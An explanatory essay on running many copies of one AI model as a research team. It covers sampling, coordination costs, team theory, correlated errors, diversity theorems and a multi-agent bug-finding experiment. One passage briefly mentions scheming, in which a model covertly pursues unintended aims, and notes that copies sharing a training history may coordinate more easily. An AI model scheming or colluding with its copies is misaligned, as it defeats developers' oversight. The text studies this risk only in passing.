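# Copies of one AI model as researchers: coordination gains and diversity costs

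## What copies of a model share, and where they differ

A laboratory that wants more research done can run 1,000 copies of one AI model instead of hiring 1,000 researchers. The copies all come from the same training run and can start as soon as there are computers to run them on, whereas the researchers would arrive over months or years, from different universities and with different ideas about what is worth trying. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) expected developers to choose copies. He argued that even a developer that trains only one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person across the board, has strong reasons to copy it many times and to put the copies in contact when their work is to produce new knowledge. The members of such a group may start out identical, unlike those of any human research group, and people disagree about whether this helps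 or hurts their research.

### Weights, context and chance

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The numbers in the formula are its weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Whatever a model has learned about programming or statistics is stored in the weights, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

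A model needs both its weights and a context to produce output. The context is the text the model works from, which includes its instructions, any documents it was given, and a record of what it has written and done so far. Each running session is a copy, or instance. Copies have the same weights, but their contexts may have nothing in common.

Chance comes in at every word. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software turns the scores into probabilities,

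$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and draws one token at random. The setting $T$, the temperature, governs how evenly the probability spreads. Near zero, the top-scoring token wins almost every time; at higher values the unlikely ones get a turn. So two copies with the same context can write different things, and because each new token joins the context, a small early difference can grow into a large one.

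Copies of a model that read the same brief have the same odds of making each choice, but each copy draws its choice separately. Suppose the weights and the brief together give a 70% chance of starting with experiment A, 20% for B and 10% for C. Out of 1,000 copies, about 700 will start on A, 200 on B and 100 on C.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, the result goes into the context, and the model writes the next command. This loop is how a system built to continue text can spend a day on an experiment. A swarm is many agents working on one project at the same time, usually with some way to communicate. Sometimes one agent directs the rest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out in *Import AI 455* (2026) that widely used coding products already let a single agent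 supervise several others.

AI agents can work in large swarms. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of agents searched in parallel through data from millions of brain cells. The introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) reports that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

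A swarm need not consist of copies of one model, though. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the rest ran on other models. Even the Claude agents may not all have been copies of one model, since models in the same family can have different weights.

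### Senses of "the same"

Whether two agents count as the same AI depends on why one is asking. The essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes several meanings that people tend to confuse.

Two models are the same in the strictest sense if they have identical weights, and in a looser sense if they come from the same base model. Developers make a base model in a long first stage of training on a huge body of text (pretraining), then adjust its weights for particular purposes (fine-tuning). Two fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of their training but can still respond differently. According to the essay, a common training history matters for safety because problems such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, are more likely to occur together in models that share one, and such models may also coordinate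 more easily.

Copies of a model share the same weights but can differ in context. Suppose a developer asks a model to write some code and then, in the same session, to check it for security flaws. The check builds on everything earlier in the session, including the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computed while reading the original request. If the developer instead gives the same code to a fresh session that begins with the new instruction, those activations do not carry over, because in the usual design the computation at each point depends on all the text before it.

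Copies may also have a shared memory, a store of notes, results or code that all of them can read and add to. According to the essay, as long as nobody updates the weights, this store is the main or only place where the knowledge and plans of a group of sessions can develop over time.

It is hardest to say whether copies share goals. Much of a model's training works by reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise, and copies can have shared or separate rewards whatever else they have in common. Two sessions of one model might solve two halves of a mathematics problem and receive a single reward for the combined answer. One model might also play the red, blue and green sides in a game, with a separate reward for each, so that training pushes its moves as red toward red's victory and gives it no direct reason to help green. The instructions in the context also matter, since one copy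 can be told to get a method working while another with the same weights is told to find fault with it. It is safer to say that copies share dispositions than that they share goals, because what a copy is trying to do at a given moment also depends on its instructions.

Two AI systems can be the same to different degrees. A reader's comment under Ngo's essay lists nine, from systems that match bit for bit to networks of different designs. In between are systems that share a stretch of memory, followed by systems that have the same network but no shared memory. The comment describes these relationships as a branching tree because an operator can duplicate a running system at any moment.

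Two copies of a model can reach different ideas after a day's work, even though their weights remain identical. Suppose a laboratory starts two copies one morning with the same brief, to make a small language model train faster without losing accuracy. Both read the training script. By chance, one then starts with the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the other with the code that loads the data. By noon the first has run eleven experiments, nine of which failed, and its context is full of the reasons they failed. The second has found a bug that feeds one file into training twice. That evening, an engineer asks both what to try next. The first proposes smaller steps at the start of training, and the second proposes a search for other duplicated files. Both proposals are sensible, and they differ because the copies' contexts now contain different work.

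If the laboratory closes both sessions and keeps nothing, a copy started the next morning will start with exactly the information these two had at nine the day before. If both copies write to a shared memory, each can read whatever the other recorded about its day. The laboratory could also train each copy further on its own day's work. Their weights would then diverge, and they would become two different models with a common base.

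### What it costs people to work together

Members of a human group start out different, so working together takes effort. They have to divide work, communicate, align goals and settle conflicts, and the effort this takes is called coordination cost. In a research group, it starts with the first job advertisement. Hiring takes months, and the group often picks the wrong person. A new arrival then has to learn how the group does things, usually from an experienced colleague who could have been running experiments.

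Reporting also gets harder as an organization grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while 1,000 people form 499,500. No organization can keep that many conversations going, so large ones send information up and down through managers, who shorten it at each level. Researchers also have interests of their own, such as credit, promotion and a say in what happens next, and some will leave for a competitor. Because people rarely write up their failures, two teams in the same building can spend months on the same failed approach.

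Economists speak of researchers "stepping on toes". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes this effect as a kind of tax on a group as it adds people.

Some of what is lost is small, everyday contact between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team has stopped holding the sessions, and it connects the decline with the agents' skill at troubleshooting. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an employee recalls an office that ran on small favours, each of which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". The employee regards every request that now goes to Claude as a missed chance for people to work together.

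### Exploring and exploiting

Any group that searches for something has to divide its effort between exploration, which means trying untested approaches, and exploitation, which means refining or reusing the best one it knows. Suppose an office moves to a part of town with forty places to eat. In the first week somebody finds a decent noodle shop. By the second week everybody eats there, and nobody tries the much better restaurant two streets farther away. This is premature convergence, in which a group settles on a good option before finding a better one. The office is unlikely to notice the mistake because every lunch was fine. The opposite mistake, insisting on somewhere new each day, is easier to notice because the office eats a lot of bad lunches and gets little use out of the good places it finds.

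Research has the same structure with higher stakes. A laboratory with a fixed supply of computers can use them all on the first method that works, or reserve some for ideas that will probably fail. How many it should reserve depends on how good the undiscovered options are, which the laboratory does not know.

### Automated research in late 2026

By late 2026 laboratories were facing these choices daily. In May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every workday of human labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company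 was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The doubling is a rough estimate, since different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Experiments also grew far less than agent activity. Naam notes that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks worth four to eight hours of human time involved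 at least one human intervention. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

As agents take over more of the research, it matters more whether a thousand of them can do as much as a thousand researchers. One view is that copies of a model avoid most of what slows large human groups, because they share knowledge, background and goals. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* states this view briefly, and the writer Dwarkesh Patel develops it in an essay on automated firms. The opposing view is that copies think alike, so they pursue the same ideas and miss the same errors.

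## The case that copies avoid the costs of human coordination

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes the fullest case for copies. It describes companies with no human staff. Patel thinks people who imagine human-level AI focus on how smart each model will be and forget that firms can copy it because it is software. The essay is about future systems that can do practically anything a person can, and Patel was only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how firms made of them will work.

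### The automated firm

Patel starts with hiring. Good engineers are scarce and take years to train. If one AI engineer were as good as Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, the company could run a million copies, each with the original's judgment and tacit knowledge (what people know how to do but can't easily write down). Because the company would pay for the training once and spread the cost over every copy, it could afford to train the model far more deeply than anyone trains a person, giving it a doctorate's worth of knowledge in every relevant field and detailed knowledge of every system the company runs.

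Patel suggests that a firm could also copy a whole team, taking a small group whose skills are known to fit together and assigning duplicates of it to a thousand projects. Such a firm need not be uniform, since a thousand copies of a team of eight would still contain eight kinds of worker.

In Patel's account, management changes even more than labour. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't oversee some 200,000 employees himself, so about 30,000 middle managers do it for him, and he receives filtered reports and dashboards. In the automated firm, copies of an "AI Sundar" replace the middle managers, review every code change and set every product's strategy. A much larger central model, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialized versions of itself and absorbs what they learn. Patel mentions several ways it might do so, including written summaries, direct edits to the weights and the exchange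 of latent representations (activations). Two copies with the same weights compute these representations in the same way, so in principle one could take in the other's without converting them into language. Patel expects almost no miscommunication as a result.

He contrasts this with people, who can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another and so spend years, often decades, learning what a job requires. He suspects this is why top achievers in many fields are getting older, and why firms pay so much to put clever people in the same city, where they can share knowledge slightly more easily.

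In a footnote, though, Patel says a firm might still want its copies to communicate in tokens, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress what it knows into something useful, much as a good boss makes people keep things simple. He also doesn't predict that one giant firm will take over the economy. Easier internal communication should make firms larger, but a firm that plans everything internally needs an outside test of whether its plans are any good, which profits and losses provide today.

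### Ava and her copies

A smaller and more exact version of the argument comes from a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had posted *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper he wrote with Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought. They defend the hypothesis that technological progress will become very fast once AI systems can contribute to AI research. A commenter objected to one of their model's assumptions. The commenter was probably titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, since Kirk-Giannini thanked the commenter for work on the forecast *AI 2027*, and titotal had published a long critique of the forecast's timeline models that June.

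The disputed assumption concerns how computing power turns into researchers. Let $C$ be effective compute, meaning the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and let $R$ be the number of AI researchers it amounts to. Then

$$R \propto C^{\gamma},$$

and the default is $\gamma = 1$, so twice the compute gives twice the researchers. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, a thousandfold increase in compute would give only about 32 times as many.

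Other work makes a similar assumption without assigning it a symbol. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the number of copies by multiplying the compute available to run them by the efficiency of the algorithms, then dividing by the compute one copy needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats growth in AI's cognitive labour as roughly proportional to growth in compute. At 2025 rates, AI's cognitive labour was growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers was growing by at most 4%.

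The commenter replied that running two AI systems is nothing like hiring two researchers, because each person brings new ideas, training and background, while the AIs are identical clones. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment in which a machine can duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory. He thinks *n* copies of Ava would contribute more good research than *n* additional engineers. The laboratory hires from a fixed pool of talent, so the more engineers it hires, the further they fall short of Ava on average. Her copies would arrive without new ideas or training, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers do all the time. He granted that $\gamma = 1$ isn't true by definition, but he was confident that it is about right for a digital researcher with human flexibility.

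As an invented example, suppose that the first hire is as productive as Ava and each later hire is 1% less productive than the one before. A hundred hires then do the work of about 63 Avas, while a hundred copies do the work of 100 if none repeats another's work. But if overlap makes each successive copy's contribution 1% smaller than the last, the copies also do the work of about 63. The thought experiment gives a reason to expect the decline in talent but little indication of how much the copies' work would overlap. Human hires also repeat each other's work, so the copies lose their advantage only if they overlap a good deal more. The commenter expected them to, and predicted "groupthink" in a company full of Avas.

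The comparison with Ava is weakest on retraining. Her brain changes as she works, but a copy can keep what it learns only in its context unless the laboratory trains it further.

Even with $\gamma = 1$, doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* accounts separately for the "stepping on toes" that occurs when researchers work in parallel. If copies get in each other's way more than people do, a forecaster who uses the human estimate of this effect will overestimate the copies' progress.

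### Thirty copies of everyone

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a similar scenario. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, each with the original's abilities but thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much thinking in total. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional computers.

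The researchers guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster, with great uncertainty. Most of them saw the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. OpenAI's later experience, where token use grew far faster than the number of experiments, fits that answer fairly well. The benefit of extra copies depends on whether thinking can substitute for computing. If the two are complements, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* allows, extra copies soon run short of experiments to think about.

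One interviewee expected large gains from better organization, because parts of a human company do work of questionable value and executives become bottlenecks for information. A workforce with shared weights might avoid both problems. But the same person suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which happen even when a company is badly run. Another interviewee doubted that progress would scale with the number of copies at all. The work might be hard to divide, or the copies might create more work by having to review each other's code, as happens when a company adds engineers.

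The five interviewees estimated that better allocation of people and computers would speed up a project by anywhere from 5% to a factor of 10 to 100. Because there were only five of them, all from the interviewers' own networks, that spread mostly shows how little anyone knew. The scenario was also more favorable to copies than Ava's, because a company that has 30 copies of every employee keeps all the variety it had before.

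### Which costs go away

Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, separate the costs of working together that arise because people want different things from those that would remain even if everybody wanted the same thing. The second kind remain because members of a group must talk, write, read and think to act together, which takes time and energy.

Conflicts of interest inside a firm are usually principal-agent problems, in which an employer (the principal) relies on an employee (the agent) who has other aims and whose work the employer can't fully observe. A researcher may oversell a result to win a promotion, and a manager may defend a failing project because it was the manager's idea. Firms respond with bonuses, audits and layers of supervision, which are expensive. Patel thinks the problem disappears inside an automated firm, where every copy works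 from the same vision. But he expects it to get worse between the firm and its owners, because the AI managers will know everything about the business and the shareholders will know almost nothing.

Copies can have different rewards and instructions, so they avoid the costs of human coordination only if the developer trains and instructs them to pursue one objective and that objective is the one the firm wants. A mistake about the objective would affect every copy.

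The clearest advantage of copying is in transferring know-how. In the 1990s the economist Eric von Hippel called information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer in a form the recipient can use. Gabriel Szulanski then studied companies trying to spread their best practices from one unit to another. He found three obstacles larger than rivalry or laziness: the receiving unit lacked the background to absorb the practice, nobody knew exactly why it worked, and the two units had a difficult relationship.

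Copying a model avoids all of these obstacles for anything stored in its weights. Nobody needs to understand why a model is good at finding bugs to run a second one that is equally good at it. What a copy has learned since it started work exists only in its context, so copying the weights doesn't transfer it. The copy can write the lesson down, and another copy with the same weights should have the background to follow it. But if the first copy doesn't know why its fix worked, it can't include the reason in the note.

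### One goal, scattered information

If the developer does give every copy the same goal, the copies are a team in the sense of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1958). Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. This is a good description of copies with the same weights and different contexts.

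The theory works as follows. Let $x$ be the true state of the world. Member $i$ sees only a signal, $y_i = \eta_i(x)$, and chooses an action by a rule, $a_i = \alpha_i(y_i)$. The team as a whole gets one payoff, $\omega$, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions, so what it can expect is

$$\Omega(\alpha, \eta) = E\big[\omega\big(x, \alpha_1(\eta_1(x)), \dots, \alpha_n(\eta_n(x))\big)\big].$$

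Nobody in this model shirks or lies. The difficulty is that each member has to act without knowing what the others have seen.

The two copies that spent a day training a small model were in this position. One ran all its experiments on data with a duplicated file because only the other had found the bug. An early message from the other copy would have given it cleaner results.

Messages also use up resources, so a team has to choose when to send them. Marschak and Radner analysed management by exception, an arrangement in which members work alone until one notices something abnormal, and then they all confer. Each conference has a fixed cost, so the team has to decide which observations are abnormal enough to justify one. For example, a duplicated file might justify a message to one colleague, but it is harder to say whether it justifies interrupting a thousand.

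Loyalty doesn't remove the need for this kind of choice either. *Organization Structure* (Thomas Marschak, 2006) reviews models whose members may as well be "well-programmed robots". Learning about their surroundings, passing on what they learn and using what they receive still takes resources. Marschak notes that collecting everything in one central place would be wasteful, because the organization doesn't need much of it. That is a problem for mega-Sundar, at least if it tries to absorb everything its copies see.

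Suppose that 1,000 copies each write a 2,000-token report at the end of the day. Sending the reports takes almost no resources and loses none of the words. But a copy that wants to know everything has to read two million tokens, and if every copy does so, they read two billion in total. Most of that reading would be useless to most of the readers, so somebody must decide who reads what, which is much of what middle managers do now.

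In team theory, whether a firm should hire people who see the world in the same way depends on how their actions interact, according to a 2002 result by Prat that Garicano and Prat report. If the members' actions are complements, so that each is worth more when the others match it, the best team is homogeneous. If they are substitutes, the best team is usually mixed. When the payoff $\omega$ is smooth, the actions $a_i$ and $a_j$ are complements if $\partial^2 \omega / \partial a_i \partial a_j$ is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

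Imagine two pairs of workers, where each worker judges correctly 70% of the time. The workers in one pair always make the same judgment, while those in the other judge independently. If each pair has to write two halves of a program that runs only if both workers pick the right file format, the identical pair succeeds 70% of the time and the independent pair only 49%. If each pair is looking for a new method and only one worker needs to find it, the identical pair still succeeds 70% of the time, but the independent pair succeeds 91% of the time. Research involves both kinds of work.

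### What the case assumes

The argument for copies depends on several factual claims, and experiments can test most of them:

- Copies can become different enough after they start, through what they read and do or through further training, to fill the roles that differently trained people would fill.
- Copies that have the same goal do in fact divide up the work sensibly and stick to the division.
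- What one copy learns can reach the others in a form they can use, and the reading doesn't cost more than the knowledge is worth.
- Fast sharing doesn't send every copy after the first approach that works.
- The copies' ideas and mistakes don't overlap so much that they cancel the gain in average talent. The fair comparison here is with the people a laboratory could really hire, who may have read the same papers and gone to the same few universities.
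- More thinking speeds up research even when the supply of computers for experiments grows slowly.

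## The case that shared priors narrow the search

The commenter who objected to the Ava example agreed that a few extra Avas would be useful and would at first raise output roughly in proportion to their number. But a large software company that replaced all its engineers with Avas, the commenter argued, would be "a literal groupthink factory", brittle because it had entrenched all her blind spots and biases. The commenter thought science depends far more on collaboration and fierce disagreement than on lone geniuses, and doubted that five sessions of ChatGPT would give a project ideas five times as good as one session's.

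Copies of a model can agree before any of them has sent a message, whereas groupthink usually develops as people talk to each other. Common training gives the copies the same starting judgments, or correlated priors, about which approaches look promising, which are hopeless and which steps need no checking. These priors can leave the model with blind spots, which are errors or omissions that every copy tends to make and to overlook.

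### Speed and diminishing returns

Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mostly helps by solving many problems sooner, and that on harder problems the gain from each added agent shrinks very quickly and may disappear. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing those problems up. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on far larger gains from parallel agents than he found in the experiments he collected, and at a billion agents the two differ by orders of magnitude. He also says he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his view.

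Clark reports a somewhat more generous estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord. In Ord's analysis, $n$ agents perform about as well as one agent that uses $n^{\lambda}$ times as many tokens. Ten agents match one agent with three to five times as many tokens, which puts $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A swarm of four needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well, but only half as many per agent, so in theory it could finish in half the time. If the same pattern held for 1,000 agents, they would match one agent with between 27 and 125 times as many tokens. Ord had hoped for a lower $\lambda$, and Clark thinks the figure is high enough for swarms to make an intelligence explosion more likely.

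Neither estimate shows that copies think alike, because a swarm would also have diminishing returns if its task were hard to divide or its agents had to wait for the same computers. A calculation that leaves out these other causes can show what shared priors would do by themselves.

### Averaging a thousand forecasts

Suppose a laboratory asks $n$ copies to forecast how much a change in training will raise a model's test score, and takes the average. Over many such questions, each copy's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two copies have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is then

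$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big].$$

The average of $m$ independent forecasts would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent estimates,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.2$ between copies' errors, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent forecasters, a hundred are worth 4.8, and a thousand are worth 4.98. No number of copies is worth more than $1/r$, which here is 5, because averaging cancels only the part of each copy's error that the others don't share. If a single forecast is typically off by 10 points, the average of 1,000 independent forecasts will be off by about 0.3, while the average of 1,000 copies will be off by about 4.5.

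The 0.2 is only an illustration. If $r$ were 0.01, a thousand copies would be worth 91 independent forecasters, which is still a large panel. Human forecasters have their own $r$, and the copies are at a disadvantage only if their $r$ is higher than the humans'.

A high correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organization Gradient Institute, warns that a failure common to all the agents in a system looks exactly like successful corroboration, because every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none reports a problem. The explainer cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those were different models, and copies of one model have more in common. If a laboratory asks 1,000 copies whether an experiment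 is sound and they all say yes, it may learn little more than it would have from asking a few.

### When one success is enough

Much of research depends on whether anyone succeeds, not on the average result. If 199 people fail to prove a theorem and one succeeds, the theorem is still proved. A group searching for a proof or a bug can therefore tolerate almost any number of failures, as long as its members don't all fail in the same way.

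Suppose 200 independent researchers each have a 1% chance of solving any given problem. The group solves

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

of the problems it tries. Now take 200 copies of a model that is just as good on average, but has a 2% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. They solve

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - 0.98^{200}\big) \approx 49\%.$$

About 67 independent researchers would do as well as 200 copies. Adding more copies barely helps, because copies can solve only half of the problems and 200 of them solve nearly all of that half. Even a million copies would solve no more problems than 69 independent researchers.

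Even if each researcher, like the model, had a 2% chance on half the problems and none on the rest, the group would still solve 87% of all the problems, provided that each person's gaps were on different problems. In general, if $p$ is one copy's chance on a problem and $p$ varies from problem to problem, $n$ copies solve a share $1 - E[(1-p)^n]$ of the problems. For more than one copy, this is less than $1 - (1-E[p])^n$, and the difference can become very large as $n$ grows.

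In small groups the difference hardly matters. Five researchers in this example would solve 4.9% of the problems and five copies 4.8%, which agrees with the commenter's guess that the first few Avas would add about as much as anyone could hope for. Greater ability can also make up for a shared gap if the gap is small enough. Copies with a 5% chance on nine-tenths of the problems and none on the remaining tenth would solve about 90%, slightly more than the researchers. But they could not get past 90% by improving only on the problems they can already solve.

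### Crowded projects

Copies can also waste effort when every one of them is capable of finding the answer, if too many of them look in the same place. Let $s_i$ be the share of copies working on project $i$. The effective number of projects is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two copies picked at random (allowing the same copy twice) are on the same project. If the copies spread evenly over ten projects, the sum is 0.1 and the effective number is ten. The 1,000 copies that chose experiments A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10% have an effective number of $1/(0.49+0.04+0.01)$, or about 1.9, even though there are copies working on all three.

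The measure gives very little weight to small projects. If 500 copies work on one idea and another 500 each pursue an idea of their own, there are 501 projects, but the effective number is about 4. Yet the 500 copies working alone might be the most useful ones in a search where one success is enough. Crowding is wasteful when the first few copies on a project would have found out whether it works and the rest only repeat the finding, but some projects do need 500 workers.

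### Diversity and ability

The best-known mathematical argument for variety in a group comes from Hong and Page (2004), in their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, each problem solver has a perspective (a way of representing possible solutions) and a heuristic (a way of moving from one solution to the next). A solver stops at a local optimum, a solution that it can't improve with the moves it knows. A group stops only at a solution that none of its members can improve.

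They tested the idea with a simulation of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, which it tried in order, moving whenever a step led to a higher value. When one solver got stuck, the next took over from the same point. With step lengths of up to 20, there were 6,840 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, ten solvers picked at random reached an average value of 96.1, while the ten that did best individually reached 93.5. The top ten used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck together. However, ability didn't vary much. In one run with shorter steps, the best solver scored 87.3 by itself and the worst 84.3, so picking solvers at random lowered the group's average ability only slightly.

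The theorem that accompanies the simulation concerns a function $V$ with a single best solution $x^*$. Let $\phi(x)$ be the point where solver $\phi$ stops if it starts at $x$. Hong and Page make these assumptions:

- No solver makes things worse, and a solver that starts from its own stopping point stays there, so $\phi(\phi(x)) = \phi(x)$.
- Every solver fails to reach $x^*$ from at least one starting point.
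- At every point other than $x^*$, at least one solver can move on.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

A large enough group of solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include every type, so somebody can always move on and the group reaches $x^*$. The rival group consists of the best performers from a much larger draw. If that draw is large enough, they will all be copies of the single best solver. When one gets stuck, none of the others can move on from that point, so the random group wins. Hong and Page note that the best solvers are identical because of a simplification in their proof, and that in a more general version they are merely similar.

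The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four solutions, two of them tied in value. Solvers can move back and forth between the tied solutions without improving, so the assumption that somebody can always move on doesn't guarantee progress. Ruling out ties repairs the proof. But she argued that the corrected result, that a group that always succeeds does better than a solver that sometimes fails, is close to a restatement of the assumptions.

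Thompson also objected that the theorem can't guide hiring, because an employer would need to make large numbers of clones of each applicant. An AI laboratory can do that with a model, so this objection loses its force here. But she also pointed out that the theorem's assumptions rule out any sensible division of work, which counts against applying it to copies of a model. If ten copies of an algorithm are set to painting a house, she wrote, "they will paint the same wall ten times over." Copies of a language model, however, draw their words at random and can read each other's notes, so the second copy may well get past the point where the first got stuck, or start on a different part of the work.

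She objected that the simulation demonstrates the value of randomness rather than diversity. When she repeated it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, every group did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original reading and replies that her result shows that we need a better account of what diversity is and how to measure it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or beside the point, but finds considerable value in what she wrote about randomization. It is hard to call those criticisms incorrect when anyone can check her counterexample by hand, although the gap it exposes is easy to close.

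Later papers also criticize the model. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

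A modest reading of Hong and Page's theorem still holds. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes Hong and Page to have shown only that "choose the best individuals" isn't true by definition. That advice suits a relay team, because the runners' times add up and four copies of the fastest runner would be hard to beat, but eleven copies of the best goalkeeper would make a poor football team. The theorem doesn't establish which of these teams a laboratory's research resembles.

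Hong and Page also suggest that a firm might prefer people who represent problems in the same way but search for solutions differently, because solvers with different perspectives may struggle to understand each other's solutions. Copies of one model should represent problems in the same way because they share weights. Whether different instructions and experiences are enough to make them search differently is an empirical question.

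### Similar choices and missing ideas

"Copies think alike" can mean that they make similar choices among options they all know about, or that none of them would think of certain options. These two problems need different remedies.

Similar choices are fairly easy to deal with. If 1,000 copies all prefer experiment A, the laboratory can list 1,000 experiments and assign each copy a different one. This is called symmetry breaking, and it works even if every copy still rates A highest. But if the copies are right about A, most of them will be working on something worse.

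If one copy writes a numbered list of ideas for the others to work from, any idea it failed to think of will be missing from the whole swarm's work. That idea has to come from somewhere else, such as a person, a different model or an unexpected experimental result.

A model could in principle write almost anything, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance. Running more copies can therefore turn up unlikely ideas, but it helps little with extremely unlikely ones. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing an idea, the probability that at least one of 1,000 copies proposes it is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and with 5,000 copies it is over 99%. If each copy's chance is one in a billion, 1,000 copies have only about a one-in-a-million chance between them. Even if one copy does propose the idea, the swarm won't pursue it if every copy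 that reads the proposal judges it a waste of computing time.

A group of people misses only the approaches that every member misses, while a group of copies with similar contexts misses nearly everything that one copy would. A model may be able to think of more approaches than any single researcher, because it has learned from the writing of an enormous number of people. But it could have far fewer gaps than each of 200 researchers and still have more than the 200 have in common. How much the researchers' gaps overlap therefore matters as much as how many gaps the model has.

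Crowding is also much easier to measure than missing ideas. An experimenter can give many copies the same list and count how often they pick the same item. Testing for missing ideas requires a list of ideas from outside the model, such as discoveries people made after its training data ended. Even then, if 1,000 independent attempts all fail to produce a particular discovery, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%, so 10,000 copies might still find it.

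## Whether copies of one model coordinate well in practice

Searching software for security flaws suits a group of copies, since an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents running on the same Claude model all received the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents with no forum to particular sections of the code.

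With a model called Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the swarm found about three times as many per token, not thirteen. About half of the swarm's finds were also outside the core directories, where the independent agents had to look. Counting only the core directories, Anthropic found the two methods about equally efficient. The swarm's remaining advantage came from its freedom to search wherever bugs seemed easiest to find. The experiment didn't test independent agents with the same freedom, which might have done as well or might all have searched the same easy places.

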